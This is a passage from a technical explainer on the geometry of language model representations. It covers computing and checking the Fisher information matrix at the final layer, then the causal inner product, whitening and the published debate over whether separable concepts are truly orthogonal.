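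Researchers sometimes hold s at its original value, which simplifies J to I/s. Xu did this in the main experiments, then repeated them with the model recomputing s. The experiments replaced the part of the state along the smallest singular directions of W, which W amplifies least. In both versions, this changed the prediction more on average than random changes of the same length did. Whether s is fixed matters much more for changes along r, where fixing it implies a change in the prediction that does not occur in the real model.

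### Padding rows, logit caps and temperature

Developers often add unused rows to the unembedding matrix so that the number of rows is a multiple of 64 or 128, which speeds up computation. F should include these rows unless the model masks them out of the softmax. Training usually pushes their probabilities close to zero, and then the choice hardly affects F. Rows of zeros added after training can affect F much more. Their logit is 0, while the logits of the real tokens may all be far below 0, because the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, and then the padding gets nearly all the probability.

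A few models, including Gemma 2, cap their logits by replacing z_t with c·tanh(z_t/c), which lies between −c and c. Its slope is a_t = 1 − tanh²(z_t/c), so a small step δ changes the capped logit by a_t(w_t·δ). The Fisher matrix is then the covariance of the vectors a_t w_t, with the slopes evaluated at the current state. With c = 30, the slope is 0.79 at a logit of 15 and 0.42 at a logit of 30. If the probable tokens all have logits near 15, ignoring the cap makes squared lengths about 1.6 times too large.

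With the cap, a step that adds the same amount to every uncapped logit can also change the prediction, because the cap's slope differs between tokens. The second derivative of the log-normalizer no longer equals F, because the cap's curvature adds a term, so code that computes F by differentiating the log-normalizer twice gives the wrong matrix.

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. This is equivalent to dividing every unembedding vector and bias by T, so

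F_T = Cov_{p_T}(w) / T²

where p_T is the prediction at temperature T. The division by T² shrinks all lengths when T is above 1, but the flatter prediction can increase the covariance. In the first context of the four-token model, T = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.49 for each drink and 0.01 for each day to 0.4375 and 0.0625. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix goes from (0.98, 0.08, 0.0784) to (0.219, 0.125, 0.109). A step between tea and coffee now has less effect, and a step between Monday and Friday has more. (As T grows without limit, T²F_T approaches the vocabulary covariance C.)

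The softmax before any sampling filter is the right distribution to use. Filters such as top-p set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, so a small step in the hidden state can push a token out of the permitted set and make the KL divergence from the old prediction infinite.

### Forming the matrix or multiplying by it

Forming F takes about Vd² multiply-adds, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For V = 128,256 and d = 4,096, the sizes in Llama-3-8B, that is 2.2 × 10¹². A processor that performs 10¹³ multiply-adds per second takes about 0.2 seconds for one context and 36 minutes for 10,000 contexts. Stored as 32-bit numbers, F takes about 67 megabytes and W takes 2.1 gigabytes.

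Many calculations need only the product of F with a vector v:

Fv = Wᵀ(p∘(Wv)) − w̄(w̄ᵀv)

This takes about 2Vd multiply-adds, or 10⁹ at the same sizes, so forming the matrix takes as much computation as d/2 = 2,048 products. Computing a single squared length δᵀFδ takes less computation than one product, because it is the variance of the entries of Wδ under p and requires only one multiplication by W. Measuring a few hundred changes in each of many contexts therefore doesn't require forming F.

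The leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors can also be computed without the full matrix. *FishBack* multiplies its metric for earlier layers by 70 random vectors, finds an orthonormal basis for the results, and multiplies the metric by those 70 basis vectors, for a total of 140 products. The second set of products defines a 70 × 70 matrix whose eigenvectors approximate the leading directions, and *FishBack* keeps 50 of them. The same method works for F at the final layer, where each product takes much less compute because it does not pass through the network.

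### Centring and precision

The formula for Fv subtracts two terms that can be large and nearly equal. If a step changes the logits of two equally probable tokens by 1,000 and 1,000.1, the variance of the change is 0.0025. Calculating it as the mean square minus the squared mean involves numbers near one million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding error can be many times larger than the variance.

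Subtracting the mean first avoids most of this error. The product is then computed as Fv = Wᵀ(p∘(x − x̄)), where x = Wv and x̄ is the average of x under p. In the example, the centred changes are −0.05 and 0.05, and 32-bit arithmetic gives the variance to within about 0.25%. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every row of W beforehand reduces the error further, because a component shared by all rows makes x larger without affecting F.

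The whole matrix is F = BᵀB, where row t of B is √p_t(w_t − w̄) and w_t is the unembedding vector of token t. With this form, a squared length vᵀFv can be negative only through rounding in the final sum.

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a step that should change a logit of 20 by 0.05 may leave it unchanged. Converting h and W to 64-bit numbers makes the softmax smooth enough to compare with its quadratic approximation, though it does not restore digits that the stored weights lack. At the sizes above, the 64-bit W takes 4.2 gigabytes.

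### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Most tokens have tiny probabilities, so it is tempting to keep the K most probable ones and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. With K = 1,000, forming F takes about 128 times fewer operations than with the full vocabulary. Let m be the total probability of the kept tokens, F_in and F_out the covariances within the kept and the dropped tokens, and Δ the difference between the means of the two groups. Then

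F = mF_in + (1 − m)F_out + m(1 − m)ΔΔᵀ

and the truncated calculation returns F_in alone. Keeping only the drinks in the first context of the four-token model retains 98 per cent of the probability. F_in is diag(1, 0, 0), while F is diag(0.98, 0.08, 0.0784). The first entry is off by two per cent, and the other two are lost entirely. The retained probability is therefore a poor guide to the error in any particular direction.

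The kept probability also varies widely between texts. *FishBack* keeps 1,000 tokens for its models with eight billion parameters and reports that they carry almost all of the Fisher matrix, but it used only contexts in which the three most probable tokens were verb forms relevant to the experiment and together had at least 70 per cent of the probability. Dario Picozzi's preprint, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found the probability spread over many more tokens. In its spectral analysis, the 512 most probable tokens held 90 per cent of the probability on average. No context reached 99 per cent with 512 tokens, and 94 per cent of contexts were still below 99 per cent with 1,024.

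Merging the dropped tokens into one token at their average position, instead of deleting them, improves the approximation with little extra computation. This keeps the first and third terms of the decomposition and loses only (1 − m)F_out, so the approximation never exceeds the true squared length. It requires w̄ over the full vocabulary, which takes one pass through W. Picozzi describes the same kind of averaging for groups of tokens in general.

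Truncating W by its singular values is a riskier shortcut. Xu found that removing the directions with the smallest singular values changes the logits less than random truncation but raises the loss more. Singular values weight all tokens equally, while F depends on the few that are probable in the current context.

### Solving with the matrix

Measuring lengths doesn't require inverting F, but some other uses, such as turning a probe into a change of the hidden state, require solving Fx = b for x. In practice F is close to singular. For GPT-2 small, *FishBack* measured a ratio of about 5 × 10⁷ between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of its metric at the deepest layer it studied. Relative rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and an inversion can multiply them by that ratio, which could leave the solution with no correct digits.

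Damping replaces F with F + αI. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the inverse then multiplies by 1/(λ + α) instead of 1/λ. This makes little difference where λ is much larger than α, halves the multiplier where they are equal, and caps it at 1/α. Damping interacts badly with truncation, because directions that affect only the dropped tokens' logits have eigenvalue zero in F_in and so get the largest multiplier, 1/α.

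The value of α should scale with F. Halving the unit in which h is measured doubles every coordinate and shrinks F by a factor of four, so α should shrink by the same factor. Picozzi sets α to a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue, typically one per cent. *FishBack* uses the median positive eigenvalue. Both rules rescale α correctly when the units change, but the result still depends on the coordinates in other ways.

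Picozzi measured the size of this dependence at the final layer of Pythia-410M. On 12 prompts, he changed the coordinates of h by invertible matrices that stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others, and compared the damped solutions before and after. The solutions agreed to within one part in 10¹² when he transformed the damping matrix along with F, but differed by a median of 123 per cent, and always by at least 54 per cent, when he instead used the identity matrix in the new coordinates. Folding the gains into W is also a change of coordinates. Damping with αI for h = g∘u is equivalent to damping with α diag(g)² for h = u, so a damped result is reproducible only if its author states which vector h is.

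The conjugate gradient method solves the damped system using only products with F + αI. Each iteration uses one product to improve the current solution. The number of iterations depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of F + αI, which is at most 101 when α is one per cent of the largest eigenvalue of F. In that case, Picozzi gives an upper bound of 85 iterations to reduce the relative residual to 10⁻⁶, whatever the width of the model. At the sizes above, 85 products take 9 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds, about a twenty-fourth of the number needed to form F. For more than about 24 different vectors b in the same context, forming F once takes less computation.

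With K kept tokens, a direct solution is also possible. If B is the K × d matrix of weighted, centred rows, the Woodbury identity gives

(BᵀB + αI)⁻¹b = (1/α)[b − Bᵀ(BBᵀ + αI)⁻¹Bb]

The matrix inside the brackets is only K × K, which saves work when K is smaller than d.

### The spectrum and the effective dimension

The eigenvalues of F show how unevenly the prediction responds to steps of equal length in different directions. Picozzi reports that in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the 40th is about half the 20th. He fitted this pattern to ranks 2 to 80, using the 512 most probable tokens in each context, and found the same with the full vocabulary. On natural text in six models, the five largest eigenvalues accounted for 55 per cent of the total, compared with about a third under an exact inverse law over 511 ranks.

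The effective dimension summarizes the spectrum at a given level of damping:

N(α) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + α)

Each eigenvalue contributes nearly 1 to N(α) if it is much larger than α and nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so N(α) roughly counts the directions that damping leaves mostly unchanged. If the eigenvalues followed the inverse law exactly and α were one per cent of the largest, the first 80 directions would contribute about 59.

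Picozzi predicts both the eigenvalues and N(α) without computing an eigenvalue. For each token, he calculates

q_t = p_t‖w_t − w̄‖²

and uses the sorted values in place of the eigenvalues. The sum of the q_t equals the sum of the eigenvalues exactly, since both are the trace of F. The individual values would match too if the centred unembedding vectors were all perpendicular, because each token would then contribute its own eigenvector.

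The prediction fails for the four-token model. In the first context, the sorted q_t are 0.491, 0.491, 0.078 and 0.078, while the eigenvalues are 0.98, 0.08 and 0.0784. The vectors for tea and coffee lie on opposite sides of the mean, so their contributions add along one axis instead of defining two. Picozzi saw a similar failure in artificial examples where the token vectors were strongly aligned.

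The prediction was more accurate on real models. Picozzi settled the method using Pythia and GPT-2, then tested it on nine models from five other families, with 64 new contexts for each. The typical predicted eigenvalue at ranks 8 to 32 was off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23, depending on the family. The error in N(α) was between 0.027 and 0.052 as a share of the available dimensions. The baseline, a flat spectrum with the same total, had errors in N(α) more than six times as large.

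These tests used coordinates in which the unembedding vectors spread equally in all directions when all tokens are weighted equally. Eigenvalues depend on the coordinates, so the accuracy may not carry over to a model's original ones. In a further comparison of 14 models, the probabilities without the vector lengths predicted N(α) better than q_t did in every model family, while q_t better predicted how fast the eigenvalues fall. The number of effective directions therefore seems to depend mainly on how concentrated the prediction is. The evidence comes from one researcher, whose code is available only on request. Computing the q_t takes a single pass through W, so readers can compare them with the eigenvalues of their own models.

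### Checking against the exact divergence

The definitive check compares ½δᵀFδ with the exact KL divergence for the same step. The exact value should come from the model's own code, starting at the point where δ enters and running through to the probabilities. If both sides use the same hand-built W, an error in W affects both and the check passes anyway. Once the model's logits and Wh + b agree, the Bregman form that Park and colleagues use gives a second exact value:

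KL(p‖q) = log Σ_t p_t exp(x_t − x̄)

where x_t and x̄ are again the logit changes and their average. This version applies only without a logit cap.

A check that uses only random directions may miss a fault that affects just a few directions, because δᵀFδ is then on average proportional to the trace of F. The check should also include the difference between the hidden states of two texts, a leading eigenvector, the difference between the unembedding vectors of two probable tokens, and h itself. The contexts should include both confident and uncertain predictions.

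The range R of the logit changes is a suitable measure of step size. At R = 0.01, the error bound on the quadratic form puts the ratio of exact to predicted divergence between 0.996 and 1.004. The divergence is then at most about 10⁻⁵ nats and often far smaller. Rounding error in 32-bit log-probabilities is around 10⁻⁶, so steps this small need 64-bit arithmetic.

The following table shows a correct result for steps along the third axis of the four-token model in its first context. Each entry is the exact divergence divided by ½δᵀFδ.

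| Length of step | Towards the drinks | Towards the days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 1.407 | 1.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.857 | 1.180 | 1.018 |
| 0.125 | 0.924 | 1.085 | 1.005 |

Each halving of the step roughly halves the distance of the ratio from 1. Averaging δ and −δ cancels the leading error, so the average approaches 1 about four times closer with each halving. Faults produce other patterns:

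| Ratio of exact to predicted as the step shrinks | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Approaches 1 | F is correct, and any larger errors came from steps that were too large |
| Settles at the same wrong value in every direction | A missing constant: 0.5 without the factor ½, 1.44 if the exact value is in bits, 1/T² without the temperature factor |
| Settles at different values in different directions | Missing or doubled gains, an ignored logit cap, probabilities from the wrong context, or dropped tokens |
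| Is near zero along the state itself but not elsewhere | The step enters before the normalization, which recomputes its scale |
| Grows about fourfold with each halving | The old and new predictions come from different computations, so the divergence is not zero at δ = 0 |
| Jumps around or turns negative at the smallest steps | Low precision |

Published tests of the approximation mostly concern earlier layers. Picozzi made 99 measurements on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, adding small changes a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each network. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. The prediction used JᵀFJ, with J now covering all the layers after the change. The measurements therefore test F and J together, and some of the spread may come from the curvature of those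 layers.

In a second experiment, Picozzi used changes whose size he did not choose. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had learned a set of directions, called features, from activations in the middle of Pythia-410M, and he switched these off individually. Over 303 such changes, the predicted divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact ones, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation. Rank correlation measures how well the quadratic form orders the changes, but it cannot detect a wrong constant, which the 99 ratios do test.

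*FishBack* tests the direction of a step computed from the quadratic form, rather than the divergence the form predicts. In small artificial softmax models, it compares this step with the one that achieves the same change in a probe's score at the lowest exact KL divergence. Across three model sizes with 300 cases each, the median cosine similarity between the two steps was at least 0.997. The steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which the paper can guarantee an accurate divergence. That radius is a worst-case bound based on the smallest eigenvalue, so the predicted divergence may still have been accurate for these steps, but the close match in direction does not establish that it was.

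In a model without a logit cap, the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state h, so the only approximation is the quadratic one. The agreement should therefore be much closer than in the tests on earlier layers. A ratio of 0.95 would be unremarkable for a change made halfway through a network, but at the final layer, with R = 0.01 and 64-bit arithmetic, it means that h, W or p is wrong.

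## The causal inner product, one fixed metric for all contexts

A metric that matches the KL divergence has to change with the context, as F(h) does. In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed a fixed metric meant to make independent properties of a word, such as its language and its gender, correspond to perpendicular directions. Their causal inner product uses C⁻¹, the inverse of the vocabulary covariance, on unembedding vectors, and C on hidden states.

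### Concepts as pairs of tokens

In this framework, a concept is a binary factor that can change while everything else about the output stays the same. Pairs of tokens that differ only in that factor specify the concept. For example, (man, woman) and (king, queen) are pairs for male⇒female, where the arrow gives the concept a sign.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. The concepts male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be in French and Russian at once.

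Each concept can have two directions, one among unembedding vectors and one among hidden states. It has an unembedding direction β if the differences w_queen − w_king, w_woman − w_man and so on are all positive multiples of β. In a model without biases, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

log(p_queen/p_king) = (w_queen − w_king)·h = aβ·h

where a is a positive number that depends on the pair. So β is a probe for the concept. A probe trained on text can also pick up correlated properties. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, a probe for French might respond to male words as well. Park and colleagues argue that β avoids this problem because it comes from matched word pairs.

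Pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", define the hidden-state direction δ. The second context raises the odds of female words but should not change the odds of French words against English ones. The concept has a hidden-state direction if the hidden states of every such pair differ by a positive multiple of the same vector δ.

A step along δ_i, the hidden-state direction of concept i, changes the log-odds of concept j's token pairs in proportion to δ_i·β_j. For separable concepts, the two kinds of direction must therefore satisfy

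δ_i·β_i > 0 and δ_i·β_j = 0

Log-odds are linear in h, so a δ_i that meets these conditions works in every context and for steps of any size. A fixed metric can therefore be adequate for separating concepts, even though the KL divergence caused by the same step varies with context.

The conditions don't require a metric, because they involve only dot products between a hidden-state vector and an unembedding vector. If we knew β for enough separable concepts to span the space, we could solve for each δ_i up to its length. But h has thousands of coordinates, so this would take thousands of separable concepts, and nobody has a list that long. A suitable metric would give δ_i from β_i alone, without the list.

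### From perpendicular concepts to the inverse covariance

A causal inner product is any inner product β_iᵀMβ_j that equals zero whenever concepts i and j are separable. The matrix M must be symmetric and give every nonzero vector a positive length. Given such an M, the vector Mβ_i meets both conditions on δ_i. Its dot product with β_i is β_iᵀMβ_i, which is positive, and its dot product with β_j is zero. If enough separable concepts exist to determine δ_i, then

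δ_i = Mβ_i

up to a positive factor. The same matrix that makes separable probes perpendicular also turns each probe into a step that changes only its own concept.

To find M without a long list of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that δ_i·w and δ_j·w are independent for separable concepts, where w is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The proof needs only zero correlation. Intuitively, knowing that a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They draw from the vocabulary because concepts that could vary freely can still be correlated in running text.

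The theorem then supposes that d mutually separable concepts have unembedding directions that form a basis, where d is the number of coordinates of h. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix G, scaled so that β_iᵀMβ_i = 1. Since they are perpendicular under M,

GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The covariance of δ_i·w and δ_j·w is δ_iᵀCδ_j, which equals β_iᵀMCMβ_j. By assumption it is zero for different concepts, so GᵀMCMG is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Call it D⁻¹. Because GᵀM = G⁻¹, it follows that

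C = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, and so GᵀC⁻¹G = D

The last equation shows that C⁻¹ makes all d concepts perpendicular, whatever D is, but other matrices do too. Perpendicularity imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves the d diagonal entries of D undetermined. Park and colleagues state that they have no principle for choosing these entries, and they set D = I, which gives M = C⁻¹. With this choice, the step δ_i for any unit-length concept in the basis produces logit changes with variance one across the vocabulary.

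A vocabulary of four tokens illustrates the result:

| Token | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

Here male⇒female has β = (1, 0) and English⇒French has β = (1, 1), and the ordinary cosine between them is 0.71. Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but also those of "roi" against "king" by 1. The vocabulary covariance has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4). A step in that direction raises the odds of female words against male ones and leaves the odds of French against English unchanged.

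The choice of D doesn't affect the directions of these two steps, but it does affect the angles between combinations of concepts, so those angles depend partly on a convention. Under C⁻¹, the difference from "king" to "reine" is perpendicular to the difference from "queen" to "roi". Another valid causal inner product quarters the squared length of male⇒female and leaves that of English⇒French unchanged, which gives the same two differences a cosine of 0.6.

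The assumption that tokens are drawn uniformly matters more. Suppose the vocabulary has three extra tokens with the same vector as "king" and three with the same vector as "reine", for ten in all. The concepts are still separable, because all four combinations exist, but French is now correlated with female. Under the new C⁻¹, the two concepts have a cosine of −0.6, and the step for male⇒female also lowers the odds of French. C⁻¹ therefore depends on which tokens the developers put in the vocabulary, and a rare word fragment counts as much as a common word.

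The theorem also needs as many mutually separable concepts as there are coordinates, which is 4,096 for the smallest LLaMA-2 model. The experiments on that model use 27 concepts, some of which are not separable from each other.

### Whitening, and why hidden states carry C

Whitening is a change of coordinates after which the unembedding vectors have the identity matrix as their covariance. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, write out the maps for both kinds of direction:

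β → C^(−1/2)β and δ → C^(1/2)δ

These maps leave every logit unchanged when applied to all unembedding vectors and hidden states. In the new coordinates, ordinary length equals length under the causal inner product. The squared length of an unembedding direction β is βᵀC⁻¹β, and that of a hidden-state change δ is δᵀCδ. Since δ_i = C⁻¹β_i, a concept's probe and its steering direction become the same vector after whitening.

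Hidden states need the metric C for a concept to have the same length as it does among unembedding vectors. If β is the concept's unembedding vector and δ = C⁻¹β is its hidden-state vector, then βᵀC⁻¹β = δᵀCδ. Squared lengths of hidden states under C also stay the same when the coordinates change, whereas under C⁻¹ they can change. It is easy to use C⁻¹ for hidden states by mistake, because many descriptions of the method give only the formula for unembedding vectors.

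Nguyen and Leng use the hidden-state version to combine examples. For each of many pairs of contrasting prompts, they divide the difference in activations by its length under C, then add up the results. Their definition allows activations from any layer, but the argument for C applies only to the final hidden state.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on the LLaMA-2 model with seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Their 27 concepts include verb forms, plurals, capitalization, male⇒female, country⇒capital and four pairs of languages. Each concept has between 4 and 63 token pairs, 641 in total. They estimated β as the mean difference over a concept's pairs, scaled to length one under C⁻¹.

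The first experiment tested whether each concept has a consistent direction. It left out one token pair at a time, estimated the concept's direction β from the rest, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto β. For 26 concepts, these projections were substantially larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as (bus, seats).

To test orthogonality, "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" presents a heat map of the absolute inner product under C⁻¹ for every pair of concepts. Most values are close to zero. The larger ones form blocks among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs. Values are also larger between capitalization and every language pair except French⇒Spanish, which the paper connects to the different rules for capital letters in English, German and the Romance languages.

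The ordinary Euclidean inner product did nearly as well on this model, with most separable concepts already close to perpendicular. "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" calls this surprising and suggests that initialization or training may have given the unembedding vectors a similar spread in all directions. In that case C is close to a multiple of the identity, and the two inner products are nearly proportional. The differences that did appear favour C⁻¹. The concept frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs such as (bad, terrible), has a high Euclidean inner product with many separable concepts and much smaller values under C⁻¹. English⇒French has a small Euclidean inner product with French⇒German but a large one under C⁻¹, as expected since both concepts involve French.

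On a second model, Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to reflect the meaning of the concepts, but C⁻¹ still worked. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens. Their poster for the paper, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, describes C⁻¹ as a clear improvement on the Euclidean inner product.

Two further experiments used whole contexts. The first computed β·h for 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. β·h separated the two languages when β was the French⇒Spanish direction, but not when it was the male⇒female direction. This supports the use of β as a probe, but β·h doesn't involve M, so the experiment provides little evidence about the choice of metric.

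In the second, they added αC⁻¹β to h, with α between 0 and 0.4, in 15 contexts where the model's top prediction was "king". The step for male⇒female raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and hardly changed those of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", the top prediction became "Queen" at α = 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2, and "king" had left the top five by 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top prediction at 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

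The log-odds in this experiment carry less independent evidence than 15 contexts might suggest. Adding αC⁻¹β changes the log-odds of token t against token s by

α(w_t − w_s)ᵀC⁻¹β

This shift equals α times the causal inner product between the token pair and the concept, so it is the same in every context. A near-zero shift for "King" against "king" therefore shows for one token pair what the heat map already shows for whole concepts. The changes in the top prediction add information because they also depend on the starting probabilities.

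A check of the uncorrelatedness assumption has the same limitation. The authors computed δ_i = C⁻¹β_i for several concepts and confirmed that δ_i·w and δ_j·w are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when the concepts are separable. Their covariance is

δ_iᵀCδ_j = β_iᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹β_j = β_iᵀC⁻¹β_j

which is the number already in the heat map. The evidence for orthogonality thus comes down to that one set of inner products.

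Relying on single-token pairs also limits which concepts the method can handle. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own, and the French word "est" is also the first token of "estuary". Nguyen and Leng add that no pair of tokens captures a concept such as truthfulness, and that (king, queen) fits several concepts at once, including the change from one playing card to the next.

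### Categories and hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework from binary contrasts to single features such as "is an animal". It represents each feature as a vector with a definite length in the whitened space. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, corresponds to a polytope with one corner per value.

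For hierarchies, the theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", so moving from "animal" to the narrower "mammal" should leave the amount of "animal" unchanged. The "animal" vector should also be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "reptile". Choe and colleagues found both patterns in Gemma-2B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

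Later papers narrow the scope of these results. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method can't place a name such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", because the name takes more than one token. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a related geometry from how often words appear near each other. It argues that the main directions of variation separate broad categories first and narrower ones later, both in simple word embeddings and in language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concepts.

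### Perpendicular nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues criticized the orthogonality evidence in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published on the forum LessWrong and later as an ICLR blog post. They ran the code for the hierarchy experiments on word lists where the theory should not apply. One list grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger and other headings. Another had five "categories" of about a hundred unrelated objects each, such as toaster, penguin and submarine. In both cases the plots looked much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed polytopes. They saw the same patterns when they replaced the unembedding matrix with random numbers.

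Their explanation begins with a model that has at least as many coordinates as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever the tokens mean. Suppose the six tokens are the letters a to f, each with a vector of length one, and someone invents a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, with a as its own subcategory. If each category is represented by the average of its token vectors, the dot product of the blegg vector with the vector for a and the squared length of the blegg vector are both 1/3. The difference between the two vectors is therefore perpendicular to the blegg vector, as the theory predicts for mammal and animal. The calculation uses only one fact about the two categories, which is that one contains the other.

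Real models have many more tokens than coordinates, so whitening can't make all token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that they will still be nearly so, because the cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. A short calculation shows how this applies to C⁻¹. Draw two pairs of tokens at random and let x and y be the differences of their unembedding vectors. Each has mean zero and covariance 2C. Under a metric M, the typical size of their inner product, relative to their average squared length, is

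√tr(MCMC) / tr(MC)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For M = C⁻¹ this equals 1/√d, and no other metric gives a smaller value, apart from multiples of C⁻¹. The causal inner product is therefore the metric that makes random token differences as close to perpendicular as possible. The ratio is 0.016 for LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 coordinates. Under the Euclidean inner product, by contrast, it is at least 0.5 if a single direction holds half the variance.

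Near-zero entries in the heat map are thus weak evidence that C⁻¹ reflects meaning, and so is the improvement over the Euclidean inner product on Gemma. The large entries are more informative, but some may come from shared tokens. For example, the token "accept" appears in pairs for two of the verb concepts, (accept, accepts) and (accept, accepted). If whitening made the three token vectors perpendicular and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the tokens meant. The LLaMA-2 heat map has no control to separate the effect of shared tokens from that of meaning. One such control would be to shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens and recompute the heat map, since shuffling leaves C unchanged and removes only the link between vectors and words.

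The hierarchy experiments now do. An author of that work replied to the critics under an earlier version of their analysis, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and described new baselines:

| Unembedding vectors | Word lists for parent and child | Is the parent perpendicular to child minus parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Child's words included in the parent's | Yes |
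| Original | Unrelated parent | No |
| Shuffled | Child's words included in the parent's | Yes |
| Shuffled | Separate words for each | No |
| Original | Separate words for each | Yes |

The test with unrelated parents shows that high dimension alone does not produce the result, because if parent and child are nearly perpendicular, their difference has a large negative dot product with the parent. The first shuffled baseline confirms the critics' main point that overlapping word lists produce orthogonality even without meaning. When the lists share no words, only the original vectors keep the pattern. This is good evidence that the hierarchy result reflects something about word meanings, although the original tests could not have shown it.

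The dispute over opposites is less clear-cut. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and argued that a transformation that makes them perpendicular rules out steering both ways. The reply estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors in Gemma. So the words for joy and sadness have something in common, perhaps that they all name emotions. In an email exchange with the critics, the authors also argued that some contexts make both kinds of word more likely, and that the two concepts are therefore separable. Perpendicular vectors wouldn't rule out steering both ways in any case, because the difference between them still defines a direction from sadness to joy, and one can move along it either way.

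Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality and study the exceptions instead. They computed β for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of β with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the deviations followed known similarities between languages. Identical spellings could explain some of this pattern, because a word such as "casa" is the same in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and may have a single token. Marinov and colleagues think such effects are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it recurs across languages and models.

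### A negative result on 17 models

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps to carry a concept from one language to another. The standard method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto another. The paper compared this method with a version that whitens the vectors first, using four language pairs and 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. As a control, it also tested whitening with covariance matrices that had the same eigenvalues as the real ones but random eigenvectors.

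Whitening with the real matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and whitening with the false ones did so in 51.0 per cent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95), and leaving out the pair that included English didn't change the conclusion. The paper attributes any benefit of whitening to damping the high-variance directions, not to the particular directions in C. But 50.3 per cent is barely more than half, so there is little benefit to explain.

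The result is evidence against others' hope that the causal inner product's directions would be useful for a wider range of tasks. The theorem behind C⁻¹ doesn't predict what happens when concepts are moved between languages, and the experiment doesn't measure whether separable concepts are perpendicular or whether a step along C⁻¹β leaves other concepts unchanged.

Two details of the method limit it further. The method whitens with the inverse square root of the covariance C, which suits unembedding vectors, but its main concept vectors are differences of hidden states, for which the causal inner product prescribes C^(1/2). The method also adds 0.1 times the identity to C. In a model where the eigenvalues of C are much smaller than 0.1, the sum is close to a multiple of the identity, so the real and false matrices would give nearly the same results.

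Another finding in the same paper fits the causal inner product better. Acharya and colleagues compared concept directions with the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance, which they computed without subtracting the mean, although subtracting it made little difference. Concept directions from hidden states lay mostly along low-variance eigenvectors, more so than random directions in 13 of the 17 models. Differences between unembedding vectors for the same kinds of concept tended to align with high-variance eigenvectors. The relation δ = C⁻¹β predicts this kind of contrast, because C⁻¹ divides the component of β along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, which enlarges the low-variance components relative to the others. Acharya and colleagues instead suggest that the network moves word meanings into low-variance directions as it processes a text. Comparing each measured δ with C⁻¹β for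 the same concept would show how much of the contrast the relation explains.

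## Where the context-dependent metric and the fixed metric disagree

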